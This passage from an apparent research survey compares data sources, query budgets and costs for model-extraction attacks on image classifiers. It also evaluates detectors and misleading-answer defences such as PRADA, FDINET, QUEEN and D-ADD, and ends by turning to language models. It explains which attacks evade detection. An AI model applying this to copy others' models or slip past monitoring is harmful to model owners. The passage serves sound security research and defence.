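| Objects | 94.5% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 41.3% | 51.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 41.8% | 59.2% |
| Food | 91.1% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 14.5% | 43.2% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 76.2% | 93.7% | 14.2% | 59.3% |

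With a shared starting model, generated images worked slightly better than real ones on three tasks, much better on flowers and worse on food. With different starting models, they worked better on every task, by at least ten points. But every copy was much worse than with a shared starting model, so the choice of starting model usually mattered more than the source of the images.

Wang and colleagues also tried sending only the generated images on which the copy was least certain, and keeping the prompt's label for images where the copy confidently agreed with that label. With different starting models, this raised accuracy on all five tasks, for example from 51.8% to 65.0% for objects.

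Generated images still work less well than the victim's own training data when queries are scarce. In the Stealix experiments, querying with the same number of real training images did better by 27 points on CIFAR-10 and 30 points on satellite images. Ye and colleagues found a gap of three points, but with many more queries.

### Medical images

Medical images are often scarce, so an attacker would have good reason to generate them. Zhuang and colleagues tested a victim model that detects tumours in tissue samples with 91.2% accuracy. A copy trained using real training data reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 62.2% using Stealix, 61.8% using class-name prompts and 50.0%, the same as guessing, using CIFAR-10 photographs. After subtracting chance from both accuracies, the ratio of the Stealix copy's accuracy to the victim's is only 0.30.

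A test on retinal scans barely separated good queries from bad ones. The Stealix copy reached 58.0% and a copy trained with CIFAR-10 photographs reached 56.1%, against the victim's 61.7%. The images Stealix generated did not look much like retinas. Refining a prompt can only bring out what the generator has learned, and Zhuang and colleagues accept that their method gains little when the generator has learned almost nothing about the subject.

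### In-domain data at one remove

Ye and colleagues attribute their results to the size of the generators' training sets. They mention one with 400 million captioned images, and argue that such sets very probably cover the victim's domain. If so, a generated image of a cat is derived from real photographs of cats, and the captions served as labels. The CIFAR-10 model that reached 80.6% without querying the victim supports this, since its knowledge of the ten classes can't have come from the victim.

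For everyday subjects, images from a pretrained generator are close in content to in-domain data, even though they are synthetic. The attacker benefits indirectly from the outside data used to train the generator, much as with pretrained weights.

This does not apply to every generator. Black-Box Ripper used a generator trained only on human faces to attack a monkey classifier. The generator indirectly gave the attacker out-of-domain data, but its images still worked fairly well after a search.

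Neither Ye and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues compared generated images with photographs found by searching for the class names, using the same victim and the same budget. For common subjects, photographs might well be faster to collect, since Ye and colleagues needed about ten hours to generate 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

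## Which source works best when budget and other conditions are equal?

Two attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers produced copies of almost the same accuracy, but one used 200 times as many queries as the other. Data-Free Model Extraction reached 88.1% with 20 million synthetic queries, and the reproduction of Knockoff Nets reached 88.2% with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The copy trained on photographs and its victim had both started from ImageNet weights, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the photographs.

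A fair test changes only the source of the queries and keeps the victim model, the answer format, the budget and the copy's starting weights the same. Few experiments do this.

### Why published results are hard to rank

Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and tried to group attacks that could fairly be compared. They sorted the attacks by the kind of data the attacker has (four options), the kind of answer the victim returns (labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients), and whether the copy has the same design as the victim, which gives 24 combinations. The most common combination, with unrelated images, top-1 labels and a different design, contains at most 11 papers. A quarter of the combinations contain none, and more than half contain three or fewer.

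Papers in the same group can still differ in pretraining, which the scheme leaves out because only 7 of the 47 papers report whether the victim started from pretrained weights. The range of tasks is also narrow, with 38 papers reporting attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and only 8 on CIFAR-100 classifiers.

The query budget also tends to vary with the image source. Attacks with real images mostly send at most one query per image in the victim's training set, because the size of the attacker's collection limits them. Data-free attacks that use millions of queries send at least 100 per training image.

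Researchers have also studied the sources unevenly. In the count of 44 attack papers in *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues found out-of-domain data most often (49%) and in-domain data other than the victim's own least often (18%). Counting the rows of their overview table gives 43% for out-of-domain data and 32% instead of 27% for synthetic data, but the order stays the same. Their comparison of earlier results mistakenly lists the Copycat attack as using probability vectors, although the overview table correctly records that its victims returned labels.

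A ranking by agreement can also hide differences in individual predictions. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied networks that make predictions from US census records. They produced thousands of slightly different versions of each copy by randomly switching off a few of its units. With the Knockoff attack, these versions agreed with the victim on more than 91% of test records. Yet when the task was to predict whether people earn over $50,000, the researchers could find a version whose predictions differed from the original copy's for 8% to 10% of people, even with at most 3% of the units switched off.

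Two copies with similar scores can therefore give different outputs for many individuals. Baltz and colleagues did not vary the query source, so their study doesn't show whether some sources reduce this problem.

### A test of three sources

The controlled study in *Attackers Can Do Better* comes closest to a fair test. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 victim models: a small network, SimpleNet (91.8% accuracy), a ResNet-34 trained from scratch (93.6%), and a ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights (97.1%). All three returned only top-1 labels.

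The researchers trained 180 copies of each victim, one for every combination of three copy designs, three sources, five budgets and four ways of choosing or altering the queries. The budgets ranged from 1,000 to 45,000 queries. The first source was CIFAR-10, which represents an attacker who has the victim's training data. The second was CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes, used as in-domain data.

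The third source was Stable Diffusion, with prompts based on the class names. Oliynyk and colleagues changed the prompts when the images looked too similar. "Bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they added 31 kinds of bird, from cassowary to nuthatch. They replaced "airplane" with "plane" because "airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in flight. Cats, dogs, deer and trucks had only one prompt each.

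The table shows results for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The copies were ResNet-18 networks with ImageNet weights, and the attacker drew the queries at random. Each cell gives accuracy, then agreement.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 (victim's own data) | CINIC-10 (in-domain) | Stable Diffusion (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% / 82.5% | 71.3% / 71.5% | 66.1% / 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% / 88.5% | 82.2% / 82.2% | 69.4% / 69.5% |
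| 10,000 | 92.0% / 91.0% | 84.8% / 84.7% | 73.7% / 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% / 92.4% | 87.3% / 87.5% | 76.3% / 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% / 93.4% | 89.4% / 89.6% | 77.1% / 77.3% |

The victim's own data worked best for all three victims at all five budgets, followed by other in-domain photographs and then generated images. For every victim, 5,000 in-domain photographs produced a better copy than 45,000 generated images.

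Real images from CINIC-10 led images generated by Stable Diffusion by 5 points at 1,000 queries and by 12 points at 45,000. The generated images were probably repetitive, so the copy learned less from later ones. Altering some of the generated images to lie near the copy's decision boundary didn't reliably help, changing accuracy by between −3.6 and +3.0 points.

CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 pictures with downsized ImageNet pictures, so unless the researchers removed the CIFAR-10 part, about a fifth of the in-domain queries came from the victim's own dataset, which favours the real images. The stated budgets also appear to leave out the 5,000 images that the attacker used to choose training settings. This affects all three sources equally, but it makes the small attacks appear to need far fewer images than they did, especially when the stated budget is 1,000.

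Oliynyk and colleagues compared their generated images with other papers' results for unrelated images, without testing unrelated photographs themselves. They concluded that their attack did better than all of these below 20,000 queries. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image source, because their copies started from ImageNet weights while the ActiveThief copies were trained from scratch. When they trained a small network from scratch, 10,000 generated images gave at most 48.6% agreement. ActiveThief reached 63.75% with 10,000 random ImageNet pictures and top-1 labels, although against a different victim.

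### Data complexity, victim accuracy and pretraining

Oliynyk and colleagues also asked whether an attacker can tell how good a copy is. Without the victim's test set, the attacker must judge the copy on images held out from the thief dataset. With 45,000 generated images, the copy in the table scored 95.1% on held-out images but only 77.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so the attacker would have greatly overestimated it. With CINIC-10, the copy scored 71.0% on held-out images and 89.4% on the test set, so the attacker would have underestimated it.

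The researchers take the low score as a sign that CINIC-10 is more complex than CIFAR-10, and the high score as a sign that the generated images are simpler. They recommend using data at least as complex as the victim's. The advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from two collections that also differ in that one is real and the other generated. Complexity alone can't explain the results, because CIFAR-10 was simpler than CINIC-10 and still gave the best copies.

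In the same study, agreement also rose with the victim's accuracy. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and copies of the same design as the victim, agreement was 90.6% for the victim with 91.8% accuracy, 93.5% for the one with 93.6%, and 96.8% for the one with 97.1%. The copies repeated 95% to 98% of the victims' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes.

Oliynyk and colleagues describe the victim's accuracy as a limit on agreement, but a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet slightly exceeded it, with 91.95% agreement against SimpleNet's own accuracy of 91.76%. A more accurate victim seems to help mainly when the attacker has good data. With 45,000 generated images, the least accurate victim was copied more closely than the most accurate one, with ResNet-18 copies agreeing with them on 78.8% and 74.0% of test images respectively.

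Pretraining often mattered more than the source of the query images. The next table shows the accuracy of SimpleNet models trained from scratch to copy the same ResNet-34 victim.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.4% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | 71.0% | 43.0% |
| 45,000 | 90.5% | 84.4% | 67.6% |

With 1,000 queries, the pretrained ResNet-18 scored 30 to 42 points higher than SimpleNet with every source. Part of that gain comes from ResNet-18's better design. A pretrained copy trained on 1,000 generated images (66.1%) beat a SimpleNet copy trained on 1,000 of the victim's images (50.4%). The choice of source mattered more when the copy started from scratch. With 10,000 queries, the gap between the victim's data and generated images was 37 points for SimpleNet and 18 for the pretrained copy.

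The victim's starting weights mattered too. SimpleNet copies trained on 45,000 generated images agreed with both from-scratch victims on 68.3% of test images, but with the pretrained victim on only 51.0%. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore advise attackers to train the copy the way the owner trained the victim. They also conclude that training a victim from scratch does not protect it, because pretrained copies of these victims did well. This qualifies Atli and colleagues' finding that victims trained from scratch are harder to copy.

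A larger copy was not always better. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the ResNet-18 copy scored 82.3% and the ResNet-34 copy 79.4%, but with 45,000 queries the ResNet-34 copy scored higher, at 96.7% to 95.3%. The study gives a single score for each configuration, so small differences like these may be due to chance, but the ranking of the three sources is much more reliable.

### Unrelated photographs against generated images

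In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the comparison with unrelated photographs that the controlled study lacks. They argue that an attacker without in-domain images doesn't need a generator, because public photographs work better and require fewer resources to prepare. Their attack, E³, selects ImageNet photographs by class name.

A pretrained language model turns each class name into a list of numbers, so that names with related meanings get similar lists. The score of an ImageNet class i is its total similarity to the victim's classes:

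s_i = Σ_j cos(e_i, t_j)

Here e_i is the list for the ImageNet class, and t_j is the list for the victim's class j. The attack rescales the scores from 0 to 1 and draws more pictures from the classes with higher scores. For instance, CIFAR-10 has a truck class, so ImageNet classes with names close in meaning to "truck" would supply more queries against a CIFAR-10 victim. Selecting pictures this way uses no queries, but the attacker has to know the victim's class names.

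Zhu and colleagues compared E³ with several other methods. Data-Free Model Extraction and IDEAL train a generator during the attack, and IDEAL uses the copy's uncertainty to guide it. CloudLeak and SPSG alter real images, while Marich selects from real images. The victims in the table and their copies were all ResNet-18 networks. The victims returned probability vectors and had 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.3% on CIFAR-100.

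| Attack | Source of queries | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-Free Model Extraction | Generator | 20 million | 40.6% | 7.3% |
| IDEAL | Generator | 250,000 (CIFAR-100: 300,000) | 65.2% | 19.1% |
| CloudLeak | Altered images | 500,000 | 87.7% | 53.9% |
| SPSG | Altered images | 5 million | 88.1% | 62.4% |
| Marich | Selected images | 100,000 | 90.7% | 69.5% |
| E³ | ImageNet, chosen by class name | 100,000 | 94.4% | 72.3% |
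| E³ | In-domain images | 50,000 | 95.5% | 78.4% |

E³ clearly beat both generators and took about a fifth of the computing time of Data-Free Model Extraction. Zhu and colleagues stress a lead of over 50 points on CIFAR-10, but they measured it against their own rerun of Data-Free Model Extraction. The original study reported 88.1% with as many queries as the rerun, more than twice the rerun's accuracy. E³ leads that original figure by about 6 points and needs only one two-hundredth of the queries, so the case for photographs over a generator trained from scratch is still strong.

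Language guidance (choosing images by class name) improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.37 points over random ImageNet images, barely more than the variation between runs. Most of the advantage must therefore come from the photographs themselves and from how Zhu and colleagues trained the copy.

They changed the training in two main ways. The copy first trains on cropped images reduced to 24 × 24 pixels, then on the full 32 × 32, while the victim always receives the original picture. They also softened the victim's probabilities with a very high temperature, 100 for in-domain queries and 1,000 for unrelated ones, which increased both the speed of learning and the final accuracy. (A further step, which adjusts the copy to unlabelled test images, added only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10.)

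In one comparison, the training method mattered more than the image source. A Knockoff copy trained on 50,000 in-domain images reached 91.6% on CIFAR-10, less than E³ reached with ImageNet images. With E³, in-domain images did better than ImageNet images despite the smaller budget, by 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 6 points on CIFAR-100. Without the low-resolution stage, the lead on CIFAR-100 was only 1 point.

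As in the Copycat study, many of the "unrelated" ImageNet pictures show the victim model's classes, and selecting pictures by class name favours these. The results therefore apply best to everyday subjects.

The generators in this comparison started from scratch, and pretrained generators do much better on small query budgets. In Wang and colleagues' StolenLoRA experiments, with 10,000 queries per attack, generated images beat the Knockoff images in nine of ten comparisons. Zhuang and colleagues also found that generated images worked better with 500 queries per class, but the unrelated images in their comparison were less varied than ImageNet.

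The experiment by Zhuang and colleagues and the controlled study by Oliynyk and colleagues both used 5,000 queries and top-1 labels on CIFAR-10. Plain class-name prompts gave only 27.4% in the former, while a pretrained copy reached 69.4% in the latter. SimpleNet copies trained from scratch reached 35% to 40%, so most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how the copies were built and trained, not from the images.

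*DiMEx* tests a still smaller budget. The attack searches the lists of numbers that Stable Diffusion turns into images to find images for which the victim's prediction is uncertain. It then generates several slight variations of each image and sends them all to the victim. With 2,000 queries, the copy agreed with a house-number classifier on 52.1% of images, over 16% better than copies made using generators trained from scratch.

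That is still a poor copy of a ten-class model, and the main comparison does not include photographs. The description of the attack also has a gap, because the search needs a probability vector to measure the victim's uncertainty, but the experiments assume that the victim returns only a top-1 label.

Together, the tests suggest that images from a pretrained generator work better than unrelated photographs at a few thousand queries, but that a large and varied photo collection can work better as the budget grows. No study has varied the budget for both sources against the same victim, so the budget at which this happens is unknown.

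### What the queries cost

Queries that teach the copy little can still be worth sending if they are cheap enough. Shafran and colleagues compare the cost of an attack with the cost of labelling the training data. An attack pays off if

n_a (p_a + c_a) < n (p + c)

Here n is the number of images the owner needs, p is the price of a label and c is the cost of collecting an image. The subscript a marks the attacker's values for the same quantities.

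For CIFAR-10, they treat collection as free, since anyone can download pictures of cats and lorries. Labelling all 60,000 images would cost $2,400 at Amazon's price of $0.04 each, or about $2,000 at Google's. An attacker who sends 20 million synthetic queries would therefore spend as much as labelling through Amazon if each query cost $2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012. For an attacker who sends 3,000 in-domain images, the break-even price is $0.80 per query.

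Prices per thousand predictions have varied. Amazon charged $0.10 according to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) lists $1.50 for Google's image-labelling service and $1.30 for Amazon's. Orekondy and colleagues gave a range of $1 to $2. The next table applies these historical prices to four typical attacks, using the $2,400 labelling bill for the break-even column.

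| Queries | Break-even price per thousand | Bill at $0.10 per thousand | Bill at $1 | Bill at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 in-domain images | $800 | $0.30 | $3 | $6 |
| 45,000 images from a pretrained generator | $53 | $4.50 | $45 | $90 |
| 100,000 unrelated photographs | $24 | $10 | $100 | $200 |
| 20 million synthetic images | $0.12 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Only the attack with 20 million queries approaches or exceeds the cost of labelling. It costs $400 less than labelling at the lowest query price, but more than eight times as much at $1 per thousand queries. An earlier generator attack was estimated to cost $360,000 on Amazon's service. Oliynyk and colleagues calculate that this sum would pay for more than 300 million queries at 2023 prices.

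The attacks do not produce equally good copies, although the break-even prices are calculated as if they did. Shafran and colleagues say that 3,000 in-domain images, 5% of the dataset, are enough to extract the model. But in their tests, even a tenth of the training images gave a copy with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the generator attack. The controlled study shows that a pretrained copy would narrow this gap.

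The $0.80 figure also overstates what a sensible attacker would pay. Someone who already has 3,000 suitable pictures can have people label them for $0.04 each, or $120 in total, so $0.04 is the most worth paying for a top-1 label on an in-domain image. At $1 to $2 per thousand, the victim's labels are still 20 to 40 times cheaper than Amazon's human ones. These historical prices therefore do not support the suggestion that annotators may be cheaper for ordinary images, though a specialised service could charge far more than a general one.

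The sources also differ in the money and effort they require beyond queries. In-domain images may need to be found or photographed, while unrelated ones are free to download. Generated images require fewer queries but more computing. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, training on 5,000 answers took ten minutes on one graphics processor, but the attacker first had to generate 200,000 images of 512 × 512 pixels, each in 50 steps. Medical images are expensive to collect and to have experts label, so the model's owner spends more, and an attack can be worthwhile at much higher query prices.

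### The sources side by side

The last table lists typical CIFAR-10 results with the conditions that produced them. In the rows that name Oliynyk and colleagues, the copy was a pretrained ResNet-18, the victim had 93.6% accuracy and returned top-1 labels, and the number of queries ranged from 1,000 to 45,000. The other rows come from different set-ups, so their accuracies can't be used as a ranking.

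| Source | What the attacker needs | Typical budget | Result on CIFAR-10 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own training images | Access to the owner's data | 1,000 to 50,000 | 82% to 95% (Oliynyk and colleagues) | Owners normally keep them secret |
| Other in-domain photographs | The subject of the task and pictures of it | 1,000 to 50,000 | 71% to 89% (Oliynyk and colleagues) | Hard to find for specialised subjects |
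| Out-of-domain photographs | The input format; class names for guided selection | 10,000 to 100,000, sometimes millions | 94.4% with 100,000 queries and probability vectors, victim 95.0% (Zhu and colleagues); 75.6% with 30,000 random images and top-1 labels (Jindal and colleagues) | Poor results on medical images, and on tasks with many similar classes if the victim returns only labels |
| Images from a pretrained generator | Class names, or one example per class | 2,000 to 60,000 | 66% to 77% (Oliynyk and colleagues) | Too little variety; the generator must know the subject |
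| Images from a generator trained during the attack | The input format | 2 million to 30 million | 88.1% with 20 million queries and probability vectors, victim 95.5% (Truong and colleagues) | Very large query bill; near-random copies on small budgets |
| Random noise | The input format | 100,000 or more | 10.6% agreement with 100,000 queries and top-1 labels (Pal and colleagues) | The victim assigns it to only some of the classes |

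## Can the owner recognise an attack from the images sent?

The owner of a bird classifier sees the images each client sends but not why the client sends them, so an attacker's photographs of birds look like normal use. Photographs of furniture or street scenes stand out because few honest clients would send them to a bird classifier. Altered and generated images often have unusual statistics.

An owner can examine the pattern of a client's queries, check whether each image belongs to the model's domain, or change the answers to suspicious queries. How well each defence works depends on where the images come from.

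### Distances between a client's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector that measures how far apart a client's images are and ignores what they show. Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the researchers expected distances between an honest client's images to do the same. In Jacobian-based augmentation, the attacker shifts existing images by a fixed amount, so many distances are the same size.

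The detector treats each client separately:

1. For each new image, it finds the closest earlier image that the victim assigned to the same class, and records the distance between them.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the average.
3. It calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, for the remaining distances.
4. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ.

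The statistic is

W = (Σ_i a_i x_(i))² / Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²

Here x_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the constants a_i come from the values expected in a normal sample. W is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on four attacks that use altered or artificial images. On a handwritten-digit classifier, it detected all three attacks they tried, with no false alarms. It flagged the augmentation attack of Papernot and colleagues after 120 queries, the first 100 of them real images. It took 5,560 queries to detect an attack that began with 5,000 random images, because it raised no alarm until the attacker started choosing images near the decision boundary.

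Attacks were harder to detect with traffic signs. With δ = 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. With δ = 0.94, it detected all four within 5,020 queries but raised many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car, which sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached. The distances between an honest client's images can therefore also be unusual.

PRADA is weaker against natural images, whose distances from each other look much like those in normal use.

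### Images from outside the domain

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, which reproduced the Knockoff attack, also proposes a filter that judges each image separately. The filter is a ResNet-101 with ImageNet weights and a simple classifier in place of its final layer. The authors trained this classifier to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested it on the victim's test images and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs.

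The last column of the table shows the best of three general methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, each set to flag 5% of images from honest users.

| Victim's task | ImageNet photographs detected | Honest images flagged | Best general method, photographs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 63% | 44% | 13% |
| Birds | 93% | 7% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% | 91% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% | 94% |
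| Eye disease | 99% | 1% | 99% |

The results were almost the same when the attacker used OpenImages photographs, which the filter had not seen in training. The filter therefore recognises everyday photographs in general, not just those from ImageNet. The authors did not test it on synthetic images.

The filter works best for specialised tasks. It would be especially useful for the traffic-sign victim, which the Knockoff attack copied well using photographs that almost never pass the filter. For the object victim, whose 256 classes cover much of what appears in ImageNet, the filter flagged nearly half of the honest images. Atli and colleagues consider the filter unsuitable for such a model.

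One of the three general methods checks the victim's confidence, on the assumption that a model has lower confidence on unfamiliar images. It detected only 5% of the ImageNet photographs sent to the eye-disease victim. Knockoff Nets similarly reports that another eye-disease victim made predictions with high confidence on every kind of image.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, compare each query with typical training images inside the victim network. For every class c, the owner chooses K training images that the victim classifies with high confidence, called anchors. When the victim assigns a query x to class c, the detector calculates

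I_j^l = ‖F^l(x) − F^l(x_c,j)‖

for each anchor x_c,j and several layers l, where F^l(x) is the output of layer l. With 100 anchors and five layers, each query gives 500 distances. A small network uses these to judge whether the query is suspicious, and the detector raises an alarm if it finds too many suspicious queries in a batch.

Yao and colleagues tested this detector alongside PRADA and SEAT on four victims, which classify CIFAR-10 images, traffic signs, faces and skin cancer. They used two attacks for each source of queries. The table shows the range of results across the victims for batches of 500 queries.

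| Source of queries | PRADA | SEAT | FDINET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 97–100% | 69–91% | 87–96% |
| Natural images | 0–39% | 0–65% | 80–100% |
| Images from a generator trained during the attack | 1–34% | 75–90% | 100% |
| Highest false-alarm rate | 36% | 4% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, PRADA flagged 28% of the batches from the Knockoff attack, which uses natural images, and 36% of those from honest clients, so an alarm was no sign of an attack. Even with only 50 queries per batch, FDINET detected 80% to 100% of attack batches, with at most 4.1% false alarms. PRADA detected none at that size, but the comparison is unfair because its test needs more than 100 queries.

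The natural images in this experiment came from the victims' own domains, with traffic signs sent to the traffic-sign victim and faces to the face victim. FDINET therefore seems to detect even in-domain queries, but its training explains much of this success. For three of the four victims, its examples of suspicious images came from the same collection as the attacker's queries, although the images themselves differed. The honest queries came from the victim's own dataset.

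So the detector may have learned to tell one collection of traffic signs from another. If so, it would also flag an honest client who used a different camera. The test on the face model was fairer, because the suspicious examples and the attacker's images came from different collections, and FDINET still detected 93% of the batches. But the honest queries again came from the victim's own dataset.

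### How many flagged clients are attackers?

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a serious problem if few clients are attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 100,000 clients and 100 of them are copying the model. A detector flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of the honest clients. It then flags 90 attackers and 999 honest clients, so only about 8% of the flagged clients are attackers. In general,

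share of flagged clients who are attackers = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of attackers among all clients, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Detecting every attacker would raise the share from 8% to only 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

To show that a detector is good enough, a study therefore has to measure very low false-alarm rates, which requires many honest clients. FDINET's false-alarm rate of 0% appears to be based on about 100 honest batches per victim. A detector with a true rate of 3% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising no false alarms in 100 batches. In the invented service, a 3% rate would mean flagging almost 3,000 honest clients.

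False alarms also accumulate as a client sends more queries. With δ = 0.90, PRADA's false-alarm rate for the traffic-sign victim was 0.6% per block of 50 queries. A client who sends 6,000 images sends 120 such blocks. If the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)^120 ≈ 0.51

In practice they probably cluster on clients with unusual images, so fewer clients would be affected, but those clients would be flagged repeatedly.

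### Giving false answers

Instead of blocking a suspicious client, the owner can return misleading answers that spoil the copy's training. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, do this when the victim is unsure about an image. The returned answer is a mixture:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here f is the victim, f̂ is a second model trained to give wrong answers, y_max is the victim's highest probability and τ is a threshold. Because ν is 1,000, the formula switches almost completely from one model's answer to the other's at τ. With τ = 0.90, an image with 91% confidence gets the victim's answer and one with 89% gets the second model's. The owner also trains the victim to give equal probabilities to all classes on a set of unrelated images, so that confidence better distinguishes unrelated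 images from related ones.

Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the defence lowers the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. In their most striking example, a task with 17 kinds of flower, it cut the copy's accuracy to 14.3% but also lowered the victim's own accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, criticise the method for its sensitivity to false alarms, since an honest client who sends a difficult image also gets a wrong answer.

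The defence assumes that attackers send unfamiliar images. Kariyappa and Qureshi write that all existing attacks do this, but the Copycat study is a counterexample because some of its copies were made by sending images from the victim's own domain. Shafran and colleagues built similarly altered victim models, but as a research tool.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, assume the opposite, that images close to the centre of a class are the most useful to an attacker. Their defence tracks how much of each central region the queries have covered. When this share passes a threshold, it returns false probabilities for further queries in the region. For images outside the region, it blurs the probabilities but keeps the top label.

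The false probabilities are meant to reverse the copy's training. Write p for the victim's true answer and q for the copy's current answer, which the owner estimates with locally trained models. Training with cross-entropy changes the copy's raw scores in the direction p − q, towards the victim. If the owner returns

p̃ = 2q − p

the direction becomes p̃ − q = q − p, exactly the opposite. Suppose the true probabilities for three species are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the copy gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The owner returns 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, which makes the copy less confident in the correct species. (If the formula gives a negative number, the defence uses a valid set of probabilities that points in nearly the same direction.)

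Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, look at a client's recent queries together. The owner stores the average μ and covariance Σ of the training images' features for each class. The defence calculates the same statistics for the client's last 16 or 32 queries and measures the difference:

d_c = ‖μ_c − μ′_c‖² + tr(Σ_c + Σ′_c − 2(Σ_c Σ′_c)^½)

The primes mark the client's values. The first term compares the centres of the two groups of images, and the second compares their spread. The defence averages d_c over the classes, weighted by the number of queries in each, and returns a random label if the result is too high.

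The next table shows results for CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The first four rows come from Chen and colleagues, who also tested adaptive misinformation, and the last three from Mei and colleagues. In all seven rows, the attacker trained directly on the answers received.

| Defence | Source of queries | Copy, no defence | Copy, with defence | Victim's accuracy, before and after |
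|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive misinformation | Tiny ImageNet photographs | 87.4% | 83.2% | 92.7% → 90.2% |
| Adaptive misinformation | Altered photographs | 63.5% | 60.9% | 92.7% → 90.2% |
| QUEEN | Tiny ImageNet photographs | 87.4% | 10.0% | 92.7% → 90.0% |
| QUEEN | Altered photographs | 63.5% | 10.0% | 92.7% → 90.0% |
| D-ADD | CIFAR-100 photographs | 87.1% | 12.4% | 94.3% → 94.3% |
| D-ADD | Generated images, probability vectors | 91.1% | 10.5% | 94.3% → 94.3% |
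| D-ADD | Generated images, top-1 labels | 89.0% | 10.2% | 94.3% → 94.3% |

QUEEN's 10% figure makes the defence look far more effective than it is. The most successful attack in the same study still used photographs to produce a copy with 84.2% accuracy, only 3.2 points less than without a defence. Honest users lost 2.7 points, almost as much as this attacker. With altered photographs, the accuracy of the best copy fell from 74.4% to 65.3%. Adaptive misinformation was less effective, with the best copies reaching 86.9% from photographs and 74.1% from altered photographs.

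D-ADD has the best results in the table, and it works against both photographs and generated images. Mei and colleagues say the victim loses less than 0.1% accuracy at worst, but their results show drops of 0.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.28 on handwritten digits. More importantly, they measured these drops on the victim's test images, which resemble its training data more closely than most clients' pictures would.

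They tested their detector separately with less familiar honest images, using a threshold that accepts 95% of honest queries. When the honest clients sent CIFAR-10 test images, only 0.03% of the attacker's CIFAR-100 queries passed as honest. When the honest clients sent photographs of the same classes from STL-10, 5.7% passed, compared with 49% for PRADA and 58% for a simple confidence test. But at this threshold, one honest query in twenty would get a random label, and the client could not tell. Atli and colleagues point out that deliberately false answers may be unacceptable in some uses, such as detecting malware.

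### Why in-domain queries are the hardest to recognise

The D-ADD experiment used STL-10 photographs to represent honest clients, and the Copycat study used the same photographs as the attacker's in-domain queries. A detector that correctly accepts these photographs from an honest client must therefore also accept them from an attacker.

An honest client of the bird classifier sends unlabelled photographs of birds to learn the species, and an attacker with in-domain data sends the same kind of photographs. They differ only in how they use the answers, and the owner cannot see that use. Atli and colleagues therefore expect any test for out-of-domain inputs to do no better than guessing against such an attacker.

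Mei and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attackers have little or no in-domain data. They argue that anyone with enough of it could train a comparable model in other ways. But such an attacker would still need labels, and querying the victim model may be the cheapest way to get them.

QUEEN is the only one of these defences that treats typical images as risky, so it might respond to in-domain queries. But an honest client who sends many queries would also cover the centre of each class, and QUEEN's main tests used Tiny ImageNet photographs rather than in-domain images.

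Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between query sources for language models. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, they tested PRADA, SEAT and a third detector, MMD, on text queries. SEAT and MMD recognised an attack that generates its own questions from templates, but ordinary questions from a fixed collection remained largely indistinguishable from normal traffic.

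The owner could also look at the number of queries, but a few thousand in-domain photographs can be enough for a useful copy, and an honest client with a large photo archive might send as many. Stricter query limits or large upfront charges would make copying slower or more expensive, but Atli and colleagues note that these measures would also make the service less useful to honest clients.

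## Do the findings from image classifiers hold for language models?

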